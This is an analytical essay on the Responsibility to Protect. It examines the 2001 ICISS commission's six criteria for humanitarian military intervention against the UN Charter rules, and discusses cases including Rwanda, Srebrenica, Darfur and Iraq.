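# The Responsibility to Protect criteria as pre-agreed conditions for the use of force

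## Why states tried to agree in advance on when force is justified

The Responsibility to Protect (R2P) is the principle that a state must protect its population from mass atrocities, and that other states take on a responsibility when it fails. The phrase comes from *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), a report by the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS), an independent twelve-member body that the Canadian government set up in 2000. The report also set out six tests for deciding when outside states may use military force to stop mass killing. Governments endorsed the principle in 2005 but left out most of the tests.

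ICISS wanted states to accept the tests before any particular crisis, as pre-agreed criteria for using force. Without such criteria, governments facing a massacre have to argue about both what is happening on the ground and what would justify force. It is hard to argue about the rule in good faith when the answer determines whether an ally or a rival is attacked. If states settle the rule beforehand, they only have to argue about the facts. The commission therefore tried to define the exceptional circumstances that justify force as precisely as it could, to make consensus more likely in any given case. It hoped that the same tests would limit the use of force and also make action easier to obtain where people needed it.

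### Criterion, authorization and trigger

A criterion is a condition that the facts either meet or do not meet. An authorization is a decision by a person or body to permit action. An automatic trigger causes action as soon as a condition is met, without a further decision. In a building, the smoke level that counts as dangerous is a criterion, the fire chief's order to break down the door is an authorization, and a sprinkler that opens by itself at a set temperature is an automatic trigger.

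In 2001, the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS) proposed six tests as guidelines for members of the UN Security Council, which would decide whether to authorize intervention. No test would set off an intervention automatically. The commission's references to "trigger" conditions, and to harm sufficient to "trigger" an intervention, can be confusing, but the same passage required several further tests. One of the six, right authority, itself requires authorization, so the list mixes conditions for using force with authorization to use it.

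An authorization does not guarantee action either. The UN has no army, so the Council depends on willing states to send troops when it authorizes force. Gareth Evans and Mohamed Sahnoun, the commission's co-chairs, observed in the International Crisis Group's *The Responsibility to Protect* (2002) that Council decisions in the 1990s often did not ensure that anyone would act, or act effectively.

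### The Charter rules on force

Any new criteria had to fit with existing law. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945 bans member states from using or threatening force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. Its wording binds the UN and not its members, although ICISS treated it as the source of a wider norm that states keep out of one another's internal affairs.

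The Charter has two express routes to the lawful use of force, one of which is self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of a state to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs". This is a standing permission with a condition attached, so a state under attack needs no prior authorization. It must report its measures to the Security Council immediately, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the steps necessary to maintain peace. Article 51 is of little use to a population whose own government is killing it, because no state has attacked another.

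The other route runs through the Security Council, which has fifteen members. Its powers of coercion are in Chapter VII of the Charter, and the Council exercises them in steps:

- Under Article 39 it determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.
- Under Article 41 it may order measures short of force, such as trade embargoes or the severing of diplomatic relations.
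- Under Article 42 it may turn to military action if it considers that those measures would be inadequate or have proved to be so.

Article 42 already contains a weak last-resort requirement, since the Council must judge that milder measures are not enough but does not have to try them first. All UN members agree under Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, and the rule in Article 2(7) against intervening in a state's domestic affairs does not prevent enforcement under Chapter VII. Regional organizations also need the Council's authorization before they take enforcement action.

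A Chapter VII decision needs nine votes in the Security Council, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully under Chapter VI. The Charter has no such requirement for Chapter VII, so a permanent member can block the use of force against itself.

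These rules lack a standard for atrocities inside a state. The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace" and makes no humanitarian exception to the ban on force. The Council read its powers narrowly during the Cold War. Afterwards, as ICISS recounted, it took a much broader view, most clearly when it treated the essentially internal crisis in Somalia as a threat to international peace. No court has the power to review such a reading. By the mid-1990s the Council could lawfully authorize troops to stop a massacre, but its members had no agreed test for when to do so.

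### Rwanda, Srebrenica and Annan's challenge

Over about 100 days between April and July 1994, Rwandan militias, soldiers and civilians killed about 800,000 people, according to the independent inquiry that the United Nations later commissioned. The killers set out to destroy the Tutsi population and also murdered moderate Hutus. A UN peacekeeping mission was already in the country, but at the United Nations' *Press Conference on Report of Rwanda Inquiry Team* (1999), the inquiry's chairman, former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, said it had been slow to start and had too few troops and too little equipment. The inquiry concluded that the "overriding failure" was a lack of resources and of the commitment needed to prevent genocide. ICISS was harsher. It wrote that people with ties to Rwanda's government had been planning genocide, and that the UN's own Secretariat and some of the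 Security Council's permanent members were aware of this. In its view there were workable ways to prevent the killing or greatly reduce it, but the Council refused to act.

Rwanda casts doubt on the view that agreed rules produce action, because a relevant rule already existed. States had accepted an obligation to "prevent and punish" genocide under the 1948 Genocide Convention. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, acknowledged in the United Nations' *Statement on Receiving the Report of the Independent Inquiry* (1999) that the organization and its member states had failed to honour it. Clearer criteria for military intervention might have made the Security Council's refusal to act harder to defend in public, but they would not have supplied the troops needed.

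The failure at Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia, was different because the UN had already made a commitment to the people there. The Council had declared the town a "safe area", so civilians fled there. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces took the town and massacred thousands of them. ICISS concluded that an intervention amounts to a promise to people in need, and that the UN and others had betrayed this one. Intervening without adequate means can leave people worse off, which is one reason the commission later asked about the prospects of success as well as the gravity of the harm.

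Annan took the problem to the UN General Assembly on 20 September 1999. NATO had bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo that spring without the Security Council's authorization. Annan asked those who objected to force without a Council mandate whether a coalition ready to defend the Tutsi in 1994 should have stood aside if the Council did not authorize it promptly. He asked those who welcomed the Kosovo operation whether it might set dangerous precedents "without a clear criterion to decide who might invoke these precedents". He did not think the Charter itself was at fault, and he declined to propose criteria of his own.

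Member states did not agree on an answer. Algeria's president stressed Africa's concerns about sovereignty on the opening day, according to the United Nations' summary, *Assembly Opens General Debate, Hearing from 4 Heads of State* (1999). In October, Sweden's representative argued that states must not use sovereignty to conceal human rights violations, as the United Nations' *Importance of State Sovereignty, Need to Address Human Rights Violations, Council Reform* (1999) reported. Brazil's representative came closest to the question of criteria. He asked when a humanitarian problem becomes a matter of international concern and how states should define which measures are justifiable, according to a United Nations (1999) press release. Evans (2004), in *The Responsibility to Protect*, remembered the debates as mostly "cantankerous exchanges" between entrenched camps.

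Annan repeated the challenge in his Millennium Report of 2000. If humanitarian intervention was an unacceptable assault on sovereignty, he asked, "how should we respond to a Rwanda, to a Srebrenica"?

### The 2001 commission

Canada responded by creating the commission, which its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, launched on 14 September 2000. ICISS's *Background* explains that he modelled it on the Brundtland Commission of the 1980s, which had eased a deadlock between economic development and environmental protection with the idea of "sustainable development". He hoped the new group could do the same for intervention and sovereignty. The Canadian government and several large foundations funded the work, with contributions from Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

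Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, and Sahnoun, an Algerian diplomat who had served as a UN envoy in Somalia, shared the chair. The other ten members were:

- Gisèle Côté-Harper, a Canadian law professor
- Lee Hamilton, a former member of the US Congress
- Michael Ignatieff, a Canadian writer and human rights scholar
- Vladimir Lukin, deputy speaker of the Russian parliament's lower house
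- Klaus Naumann, a German general who had chaired NATO's Military Committee during the Kosovo crisis
- Cyril Ramaphosa, a South African businessman and former secretary-general of the African National Congress
- Fidel Ramos, a former president of the Philippines
- Cornelio Sommaruga, a Swiss former president of the International Committee of the Red Cross
- Eduardo Stein, a former foreign minister of Guatemala
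- Ramesh Thakur, an Indian scholar at the United Nations University

Evans described the membership as evenly divided between developed and developing countries, which is correct only if Lukin and Sommaruga are counted in neither group. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, only Russia and the United States had nationals on the commission, though the commission consulted in China, France and the United Kingdom.

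The commissioners held five full meetings between November 2000 and September 2001. From January to July 2001, they ran 11 roundtables and national consultations in cities including Maputo, Cairo, New Delhi and Beijing. Over 200 people from governments, NGOs, universities and think tanks took part. The commissioners revised successive drafts and agreed unanimously on the terms of the report after four days of discussion in Wakefield, Canada, in August 2001.

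The ICISS members endorsed their report unanimously despite real differences. In the foreword, the co-chairs admitted that some members would have preferred a wider range of harms to count as grounds for force, and others a narrower one. Members also disagreed on how much room to leave for action without the Security Council's approval. The text reflects what all twelve thought was politically achievable and matches no single member's preferred views. The six tests are therefore a compromise among well-informed individuals, and no government had bound itself to anything by taking part in a roundtable.

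### From a right to a responsibility

ICISS is best known for changing the terms of the debate from a state's "right to intervene" to its "responsibility to protect". The commission objected that talking about a right focuses attention on the claims of the intervening states rather than on the people in danger, and neglects both prevention and reconstruction. It also biases the debate, because it tends to make anyone who opposes an intervention look anti-humanitarian. The commission dropped the phrase "humanitarian intervention" as well, after relief organizations objected to applying the word "humanitarian" to any military action.

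The commission replaced it with a responsibility to protect people that falls primarily on their own state. The broader community of states takes on this responsibility when that state is unable or unwilling to protect its people or is itself the perpetrator. The responsibility covers prevention, reaction and rebuilding, and military force is a form of reaction reserved for extreme cases.

Under the new wording, a state that does nothing owes some account of why, because it has a responsibility rather than a right it can leave unused without comment. The commission conceded that the change left all the moral, legal and practical questions open, and that state practice was not yet strong enough to support a new rule of customary international law (law that arises from what states consistently do out of a sense of obligation).

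### The six tests

Lists of conditions for intervention were already plentiful in 2001. ICISS believed that they had a great deal in common, and International Crisis Group readers learned from Evans and Sahnoun that most of the common ground came from "just war" theory, the long tradition of moral thought about when war is permissible. The commission reduced it to six tests:

- Just cause: large-scale loss of life or large-scale ethnic cleansing must be occurring or imminent.
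- Right intention: the main purpose of the intervening states must be to halt or avert human suffering, whatever other motives they have.
- Last resort: those states must have explored every non-military option and have reasonable grounds for believing that lesser measures would not succeed.
- Proportional means: the scale, duration and intensity of the operation must be the minimum necessary to protect the people at risk.
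- Reasonable prospects: the operation must have a reasonable chance of success, and its consequences must not be likely to be worse than those of inaction.
- Right authority: states must seek the Security Council's authorization before any operation begins.

Just cause is the threshold, and an intervention must also satisfy the four precautionary tests that follow it. The commission asked the General Assembly to adopt the threshold and the precautionary tests in a declaratory resolution, and asked the Security Council's members to seek agreement on guidelines covering all six criteria. Some of the people it consulted wanted a new treaty or even an amendment to the Charter, but the commission thought it premature to judge what would prove possible.

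### Terrorism and self-defence

The commission had largely finished its work when terrorists attacked New York and Washington on 11 September 2001. Its members met again in Brussels at the end of that month and adjusted the text. In the foreword to the ICISS report, the co-chairs described protecting people in other states and responding to an attack on one's own state as fundamentally different problems. Article 51 of the Charter already gives explicit authority to respond to an attack. A year later, in the International Crisis Group article, Evans and Sahnoun made the same distinction for "hot preemption", meaning strikes on countries believed to be irresponsibly acquiring weapons of mass destruction. They argued that the debate over such strikes is about how far a state may go in defending itself.

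The separation is incomplete. The foreword also describes the four precautionary tests as applicable, on the face of it, to military action against terrorists, but does not extend the just cause threshold in the same way. ICISS also included cases where actions inside one state directly threaten people outside it in its account of the fallback responsibility.

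## Just cause: how much harm, how certain and how soon

ICISS began from a presumption against intervention. It compared the rule that states keep out of one another's affairs to the medical principle "first do no harm". Intervention can inflame civil conflict, and rebels who expect outside help have a reason to use violence to attract it. But in its consultations, ICISS found that even the states most opposed to infringements of sovereignty accepted a few exceptions for emergencies. Its just cause threshold defines those emergencies.

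### The wording of the threshold

The commission reserved military force for "serious and irreparable harm" to people that was already happening or "imminently likely". The harm must take at least one of two forms:

- Loss of life, which must be "large scale", "actual or apprehended, with genocidal intent or not". It must result from deliberate state action, from a state's neglect or inability to act, or from the failure of the state.
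- Ethnic cleansing, which must also be large scale and "actual or apprehended". It may take the form of killing, forced expulsion, acts of terror or rape.

"Apprehended" here means feared or expected. Either form of harm is enough by itself, so mass expulsion can meet the threshold even if it kills few people.

Killing can meet the threshold without genocidal intent, and the killers need not work for the government. ICISS saw "no basic moral difference" between state and non-state actors who put people at risk, so it included state collapse that exposes people to mass starvation or civil war. It also included overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes where the state is unwilling or unable to cope or to call for help. A government that let people die after a cyclone could therefore meet the threshold without attacking anyone. For catastrophes, the commission wrote "significant" rather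 than "large scale" loss of life and did not explain the difference.

The harm also does not have to cross a border. This creates a legal difficulty, because the Security Council must find a threat to the peace, or something graver, before it can authorize force under Chapter VII. The commission was confident that the Council would usually find such a threat in extreme cases, as it had in the 1990s. The legal scholar Emma McClean considered the same practice inconsistent in *The Responsibility to Protect: A 'Just' Intervention?* She found that the Council tended to insist on an international dimension, such as refugees crossing a border, and to stress the "unique character" of each crisis. Given that record, a massacre that drove nobody abroad could satisfy just cause and still be difficult to bring under Chapter VII.

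The commission excluded three grounds that governments and others had used to justify intervention:

- Human rights violations short of killing or ethnic cleansing, such as systematic racial discrimination or the imprisonment of political opponents. These may call for sanctions but not for military action.
- The military overthrow of a democratic government. Here too the commission favoured sanctions and the withdrawal of recognition and credit.
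- The rescue of a state's own nationals abroad, which the commission left to the existing law of self-defence.

These exclusions do not rule out force on other grounds. After a coup, for example, the Council might authorize intervention because regional security is at risk, or the ousted government might ask for military help. The commission would not count either case as intervention for human protection unless large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing was also happening or threatened.

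### "Large scale" without a number

ICISS did not specify how many deaths count as "large scale". It predicted, without giving evidence, that most cases would cause little dispute, but it expected disagreement in some marginal cases, such as a series of small incidents that gradually add up to a large atrocity.

Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, wanted a firmer standard. Pape (2012), in *When Duty Calls*, argued that the two existing standards fail in opposite directions. Genocide sets the bar too high. R2P sets it so low that almost any case of anarchy or tyranny would create obligations beyond what states can fulfil. His "pragmatic standard of humanitarian intervention" has three requirements:

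- The government is sponsoring an ongoing campaign of mass homicide.
- The intervening states have a viable plan with low expected casualties for their own forces.
- They have a workable strategy for giving the threatened population lasting security.

Under Pape's first requirement, as quoted in Global Observatory's *Debating the Use of Force* (2013), the campaign must be one "in which thousands have died and thousands more are likely to die". "Thousands" is only an order of magnitude, but it is still more definite than "large scale". Pape's standard is also narrower because it requires a government to be behind the killing, which leaves out famine in a collapsed state and massacres by rebels, and because it counts only homicide, which leaves out mass expulsion with few deaths.

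Pape's own use of the standard depended little on the number of deaths. According to Frederic Hof, writing for the Atlantic Council (2014), Pape noted in the spring of 2012 that Libyan forces had killed 2,000 people in about a month, while Syrian forces had killed 8,000 civilians in a year. The monthly rate in Syria was about a third of that in Libya. Pape still considered the Syrian campaign mass homicide, though in "slow motion". He supported intervention in Libya and not in Syria because he saw no way to stop the Syrian killing from the air without heavy losses, and no prospect of lasting security afterwards. Hof argued that Syria met the standard by 2014 because the government had turned to shelling and bombing areas outside its control, which gave outside air forces separate targets such as artillery and airfields. Both he and Pape used military feasibility to distinguish between cases.

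Gareth Evans and Ramesh Thakur, the principal drafters of the 2001 report, answered Pape in the same journal with *Humanitarian Intervention and the Responsibility to Protect (R2P)* (2013). They did not object to his figure. They agreed that the bar for military force should be high, and they regarded "ongoing campaign of mass homicide" as one way of expressing how serious the risk must be. But they complained that Pape had judged R2P by its 2001 version and ignored the 2005 text, in which governments confined it to genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They also thought that returning to the language of "humanitarian intervention" would make international agreement impossible, because many developing countries associate the term with colonial rule.

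They conceded that Pape was right to call the 2001 benchmark of a "population suffering serious harm" too broad, which was more than they needed to concede. In the 2001 report, that phrase appears in the general principle about when responsibility passes to other states, whose responses include sanctions and prosecution as well as force. The report sets a separate, higher threshold for military intervention. Pape's charge about tyranny is wrong even for the 2001 text, because ICISS excluded repression from that threshold unless it involved mass killing or ethnic cleansing. His charge about anarchy is stronger, since state collapse and natural disasters can both qualify.

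A related dispute arose over whether a death toll used to select cases for study was also a threshold for force. Alex Bellamy, a scholar of R2P, had compiled a list of episodes since 1990 in which attackers intentionally killed at least 5,000 civilians. Pape treated the 21 episodes from 1990 to 2010 as cases that would qualify for intervention under R2P. In Bellamy and Pape's *Reconsidering the Cases of Humanitarian Intervention*, Bellamy replied that he had chosen the cut-off for research and had never proposed it as a threshold for force. Pape responded that supporters of R2P who disagreed with his reading should name the mass atrocities since 1990 that would not demand armed intervention once peaceful measures had failed.

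The challenge has some merit, because without a number it is hard to say which massacres fall below the threshold. But it depends on the assumption that a case which passes the tests of just cause and last resort must lead to intervention. Under the 2001 scheme, such a case could still fail the tests of proportional means, reasonable prospects, right intention or authority.

A minimum death toll would make it easier to compare crises and harder for governments to call a large massacre a marginal case. But governments that did not want to act could wait for the count to reach the minimum, or dispute the count. A death toll also cannot measure expulsion or rape, which make up much of ethnic cleansing. Evans and Thakur did not supply a figure in 2013 either. Under their restatement of the test, the threatened harm must be "of such a kind and scale" as to justify force at first sight, which leaves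 the decision to whoever applies it.

### Acting before the killing starts

ICISS allowed military action "as an anticipatory measure in response to clear evidence of likely large scale killing". It argued that states would otherwise have to wait for a genocide to begin before they could act to stop it, which it considered morally untenable.

How early this permission allows force depends on which of the commission's phrases governs. "Imminently likely" requires the harm to be probable and close. "Clear evidence of likely" killing sets a standard for evidence and probability but no time limit. "Apprehended" might cover any harm that someone fears. The first phrase permits only pre-emptive force, used against an attack that is about to happen, but a government could use the looser phrases to defend preventive force, used against a danger that is distant or still uncertain.

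The stricter reading fits the report better, because "imminently likely" is part of the opening condition that every case must meet. Evans and Thakur later took the same position, arguing that it makes no sense to wait when a genocide is about to break out, as observers reasonably expected in Rwanda in 1994. They distinguished this from acting on a suspicion that one might break out "at some undefined point in the future". Neither they nor the commission said how probable the killing must be.

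Pape's standard rules out both kinds of anticipatory force. It requires that thousands have already died, so, as the Global Observatory points out, even an imminent massacre would not justify intervening in advance. Yet Pape had criticized the genocide standard because it is often too late to stop the killing by the time a genocide is clearly under way. His lower threshold reduces that problem but does not remove it. In Rwanda, about 800,000 people died in roughly 100 days, an average of 8,000 a day, so the killing could have passed his threshold within a day or two. But troops take much longer than that to assemble and deploy, and his rule would not have let them intervene before the killing began.

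Waiting does have the advantage of producing proof. When states act on a forecast and the massacre does not happen, nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention. Supporters can credit the operation with saving a city, and critics can doubt that the danger was real, as they did over Benghazi in 2011. The commission responded by requiring clear evidence, which raises the question of who provides it.

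### Who establishes the facts

Agreeing on criteria beforehand is supposed to limit states' arguments to the facts, and ICISS recognized that these would be disputed. The parties to a conflict produce competing versions of events, often specifically to mislead opinion abroad. The commission thought the ideal solution would be a report from a universally respected, impartial source outside government, covering how grave the situation was and whether the state was unable or unwilling to deal with it.

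Many of the people the commission consulted suggested the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose staff work in war zones around the world. The Red Cross was "absolutely unwilling" to take the role because it has to stay out of political decisions, and be seen to stay out of them, to work anywhere on the ground. The commission accepted this. If the Red Cross certified that a country met the conditions for invasion, governments and armed groups would have good reason to keep its staff away from prisoners and wounded people.

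The commission concluded that no institution could put just cause beyond argument in every case. It suggested several partial substitutes:

- Reports that UN bodies, such as the High Commissioners for Human Rights and for Refugees, already produce in their normal work.
- Assessments by other credible international organizations, by NGOs and sometimes by the media.
- A special fact-finding mission, which the Security Council or the Secretary-General could send if there was time.
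- The Secretary-General's power under Article 99 of the Charter to bring threats to peace to the Council's attention. The commission considered this power much underused.

No finding from these sources binds the Council. Its members decide both whether the evidence meets the threshold and whether to authorize force, so a government that opposes an intervention for other reasons can call the evidence insufficient.

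The facts are hardest to establish for anticipatory action. A fact-finding mission can count graves and burned villages after a massacre, but evidence that one is planned is more likely to come from informants or intercepted messages, which governments are often reluctant to publish. When killing is imminent, there may also be no time to send a mission.

### Darfur in 2004 and 2005

The conflict in Darfur, in western Sudan, tested the threshold soon after the commission proposed it. Rebels took up arms in February 2003, and the government responded with its own forces and allied militias known as the Janjaweed. According to McClean, the Security Council did not find a threat to the peace until July 2004. By then, air and ground attacks had killed thousands of people, and an estimated 200,000 had fled to neighbouring Chad.

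Much of the public argument was about whether this was genocide. The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as certain acts, such as killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, committed with intent to destroy that group in whole or in part. A small massacre can therefore be part of a genocide even when a much larger one is not.

On 9 September 2004 Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, told a Senate committee that genocide had taken place in Darfur and that Sudan's government and the Janjaweed were responsible. He relied on a State Department team's interviews with more than 1,100 refugees in Chad. He also said the finding did not require the United States to take new action.

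At the Council's request, the UN Secretary-General set up a commission of inquiry under Antonio Cassese, an Italian international lawyer. In January 2005 it concluded that Sudan's government had not pursued a policy of genocide, although some individuals might have acted with genocidal intent. In its view, those who planned the attacks on villages mainly wanted to drive people out as part of a war against the rebels. It found that government forces and militias had killed civilians, destroyed villages, raped women and driven people from their homes on a wide scale. It considered that these acts could amount to crimes against humanity, which might be no less serious than genocide.

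The two findings conflict only on intent. Both describe mass killing by the government and its allies, which meets ICISS's first form of harm, large-scale loss of life "with genocidal intent or not". The inquiry's main reason for doubting a policy of genocide also points towards the second form, ethnic cleansing, because ICISS listed forced expulsion as one of its means. A government applying the 2001 threshold would therefore not have needed to decide whether Powell or Cassese was right about intent.

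Finding just cause in Darfur would not have required an exact death toll. In March 2005 the State Department estimated that the conflict had caused between 63,000 and 146,000 deaths above the normal level since March 2003. A month later the Coalition for International Justice, an advocacy group, put the toll at nearly 400,000. The highest figure was about six times the lowest, but even the lowest was large scale by any ordinary meaning. Many of these people died of disease and hunger after fleeing their homes. Their deaths count under the 2001 wording, which covers state neglect as well as deliberate killing. It is less clear that they would count as homicide under Pape's standard, although the direct killings alone appear to have reached the thousands.

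A test that does not require intent is also quicker to apply. Courts usually have to infer intent from orders, speeches and patterns of attack, which takes years. McClean notes that the International Court of Justice found Serbia in breach of its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica. That judgment came in 2007, twelve years after the massacre. A threshold for stopping killings has to be usable while they are going on. In *The New Standard for Humanitarian Intervention*, Pape similarly argued that the genocide standard helped to hold criminals to account afterwards but did not halt atrocities in progress.

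The clearer answer might not have brought a faster response. McClean attributes the Security Council's weak initial response mainly to the threat of a veto by Russia and China, which no definition of harm could have removed. The evidence was also disputed. In 2007 a UN Human Rights Council mission led by the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams found that Sudan had "manifestly failed" to protect its people. Bellamy recounts that Arab and Asian members of that council denounced the report. Sudan had refused the team visas, so the team had gathered its evidence without entering Darfur, and opponents cited this to reject its findings.

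## Right intention, last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects

Darfur met the just cause threshold, but under the 2001 scheme an intervention there would also have had to pass the four precautionary tests. ICISS expected these tests and just cause together to strictly limit the use of force. It knew that governments might misuse its work, and wrote that its purpose was "not to license aggression with fine words".

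### Just war ancestry

Right intention is the oldest of the four criteria. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas wrote in the question on *War* in his *Summa Theologiae* that a just war required the authority of a ruler, a just cause and an upright intention. A war that met the first two conditions could still be wrong if those waging it had a depraved intention, such as a thirst for vengeance or a lust for domination.

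For Aquinas, just cause required that the people under attack deserve it because of some fault, and he quoted Augustine's definition of just wars as wars that avenge injuries. ICISS, by contrast, allowed force only to halt or avert suffering, so punishing a government for past crimes is not a sufficient reason for war under its tests.

Last resort, proportionality and prospects of success were added to just war theory after Aquinas, whose three requirements did not include them. They deal with the consequences of war. Hurka (2014), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, explains that a theory mainly about rights and duties needs them because it would not be credible if it ignored the death and destruction that war causes. A war with no reasonable hope of success causes destruction for no purpose. A war that succeeds is still wrong if the destruction is excessive compared with the benefits, or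 if a less harmful method could have achieved them.

The commission kept these ideas but moved proportionality, which in just war theory compares the harm a war does with the good it achieves. ICISS put that comparison under reasonable prospects and used "proportional means" for a separate requirement, that an operation be no larger than its protective aim needs. McClean quotes Thomas Weiss, the political scientist who led the commission's research, as calling the result "a modified just war doctrine". She attaches little significance to differences between such lists, but this one affects how the tests work, because an operation can be as small as possible and still do more harm than good.

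### Right intention

The main purpose must be to halt or avert suffering, so an operation fails the test if it aims from the outset to change borders or advance one armed group's claim to self-determination. Intervening states may have to occupy territory, but occupation must not be an objective in itself. They should commit from the start to returning the territory afterwards or, if that is impossible, to placing it under temporary UN administration.

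ICISS also ruled out overthrowing a government as an aim in itself, but it allowed intervening states to disable a government's capacity to harm its own people. If an army is shelling a city on its government's orders, outside forces may destroy the artillery and cut the army's supply lines, even if the government then collapses, but they may not use the shelling as an opportunity to install a government they prefer.

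Disabling a regime's capacity to kill is hard to distinguish from overthrowing it when its leaders are directing the killing and would resume it once foreign troops left. Removing them might then be the only way to disable that capacity. The commission accepted that what is necessary "will vary from case to case", which leaves intervening states room to present regime change as protection, as critics accused NATO of doing in Libya in 2011.

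Governments can lie about their purposes, so ICISS suggested three kinds of evidence:

- whether several states are acting together rather than one alone
- whether the people the operation is meant to help support it
- whether other countries in the region support it

Some of those the commission consulted treated these as separate criteria. The commission made them part of right intention, so failing one counts against an intervention but does not automatically rule it out.

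An intervention can meet the test of right intention with mixed motives, as long as protection remains its main purpose. ICISS considered complete disinterestedness an ideal that states would rarely reach, and thought some self-interest might even be politically necessary. A government that spends money and risks its soldiers' lives may have to show its own citizens what they gain. For example, it might want to prevent a flow of refugees or stop terrorists from finding a haven in a neighbouring country.

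### Last resort

The requirement to explore every non-military option allows states to skip some measures, because there is often no time to try each one. But states need reasonable grounds for believing that any measure they skip would not have succeeded.

In a conflict between a government and a rebel minority, the commission took last resort to mean that outside states must induce the two sides to negotiate. It held that a ceasefire, monitored by international peacekeepers if necessary, is always better than force if it is possible. The lasting solution will often be a compromise that gives the minority autonomy and keeps the country whole. States can consider force only when good-faith attempts at such a compromise have failed because one or both sides refused to make concessions, and when full-scale violence has begun or is expected.

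The judgement is counterfactual, since nobody can observe what an untried measure would have achieved. Decision-makers have to infer it from evidence such as how the government responded to earlier pressure, whether it kept previous ceasefires, and how long sanctions would take to work. If they give up on diplomacy too early, they start a war that a settlement could have avoided, but people die while they wait if they persist too long. At the Rwandan genocide's average rate of about 8,000 deaths a day, about 56,000 people would die during a week spent on one more failed diplomatic mission.

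ICISS also wrote that states can justify military force only when "the responsibility to prevent has been fully discharged". Taken literally, this would have barred a rescue in Rwanda because the outside world had done too little beforehand, and the victims would have suffered for that neglect. The report's next sentences, which excuse states from trying every option, suggest that the commission did not mean this.

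Some just war theorists avoid the problem of sequence by treating last resort as a comparison of harms. In *Last Resort and Proportionality*, a chapter on the ethics of war, the condition is met when military action is the least evil means of resisting a great evil. Force could then come before other measures if those measures would do more harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to War* point out that if the only alternative to war is submission, last resort becomes the same question as proportionality. If no sanction or envoy can stop a massacre in time, the only remaining comparison is between intervening and doing nothing, which the commission covered under reasonable prospects.

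### Proportional means

An operation must be no larger, longer or more intense than is necessary to protect people, and it must not affect the target country's political system more than that purpose requires. For example, an intervention would fail this test if the intervening states conquered the whole country when a protected zone in one province would have saved the threatened population.

ICISS added that the means should be "in line with the magnitude of the original provocation". This standard can conflict with the first. If a small group of victims is trapped behind a strong army, for example, protecting them may take far more force than is proportionate to the size of the massacre. The commission admitted that people might argue over the practical implications in each case, but considered the principles clear enough.

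The minimum operation needed to protect a population can be large. At Srebrenica, the UN promised protection without providing the means to deliver it. In its separate operational principles, the commission called for resources that match the mandate and warned that protecting the intervening troops must not become the main objective. It also called for gradual increases in force, because the aim is to protect a population, not to defeat a state. Commanders may find these principles hard to combine, because a slow build-up gives the killers more time.

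Intervening states must also obey international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit how armies fight. ICISS thought there was a case for higher standards in these operations because they are much more narrowly targeted than all-out war.

### Reasonable prospects

The reasonable prospects test requires states to forecast whether the operation would succeed and what would happen without it. ICISS did not say how high the chance of success must be.

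The commission's main concern was that a rescue might start a larger war. It accepted that some people "simply cannot be rescued except at unacceptable cost", and that force is not justified in such cases, however painful this is. The reasonable prospects test can therefore rule out intervention even when a government is committing genocide and peaceful measures have failed. It can also rule out intervention against a small state if a powerful ally would fight on that state's side.

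### Major powers and double standards

ICISS acknowledged that the reasonable prospects test would probably rule out military action against any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, even if every other condition were met. It found it difficult to imagine such action avoiding a major conflict or achieving its original aim. It said the same of other major powers, without naming them. The test matters more for those powers because they have no veto. The permanent members can already veto any authorization to use force against them, so the test adds a moral reason against action that already faces a legal obstacle.

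The commission recognized that this raised the problem of double standards. It answered that being unable to intervene in every justified case is no reason to refuse to intervene in any. It also noted that major powers are still open to sanctions and other pressure, citing the international pressure on Indonesia over East Timor.

In *War in Iraq* (2004), Kenneth Roth, then executive director of Human Rights Watch, considered the objection that outsiders could not justify a rescue in Iraq while neglecting people in equal or greater need elsewhere. In the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, violence, disease and exposure had killed an estimated three million or more people in recent years, and outside intervention had been late and modest. Roth thought it would be callous to ignore one group of victims because the world had neglected another, and that states should intervene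 in both cases if both qualified.

This reasoning is convincing from the victims' point of view, since people facing a massacre in a weak state gain nothing if outsiders refuse to help them for the sake of consistency. It is less convincing as a reply to governments asked to accept the criteria in advance. Weak states would be agreeing to a rule that could lead to military action against them but almost never against the strongest states. The test also gives governments a reason to acquire the ability to start a major war, since that ability protects them from intervention.

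### Iraq in 2003 and the killings of 1988

In March 2003 a coalition led by the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval and overthrew Saddam Hussein's government. The coalition had argued mainly that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. After months of searching found none, the Bush administration relied increasingly on the claim that Saddam was a tyrant who deserved to be removed. Roth assessed whether the war qualified as a humanitarian intervention on those grounds. Human Rights Watch had called for military intervention to stop genocide in Rwanda and Bosnia, but had taken no position on invading Iraq.

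Roth drew on the ICISS report but used his own versions of its tests. His threshold was ongoing or imminent genocide, or comparable mass slaughter or loss of life. It is narrower than the commission's just cause threshold because it excludes mass expulsion with few deaths. He preferred approval by the Security Council or another multilateral body but did not insist on it in an emergency.

Human Rights Watch estimated that Iraq's government had killed or "disappeared" about 250,000 of its own people over 25 years. In the 1988 Anfal campaign alone, it had killed some 100,000 Kurds, which the organization considered genocide. Roth believed intervention would have been justified then. By March 2003 the killing had declined. Executions and torture continued, but nobody claimed they were anywhere near the scale of 1988.

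Roth rejected the earlier killings as grounds for war because humanitarian intervention exists to stop mass murder, not to punish it. War kills people, he argued, and only the prospect of saving many others can justify that. An intervention during the Anfal could have saved Kurds whom the government was about to kill, but an invasion fifteen years later could not. Roth wanted the perpetrators prosecuted instead, and his organization had spent years looking for a government willing to bring a genocide case against Iraq but found none.

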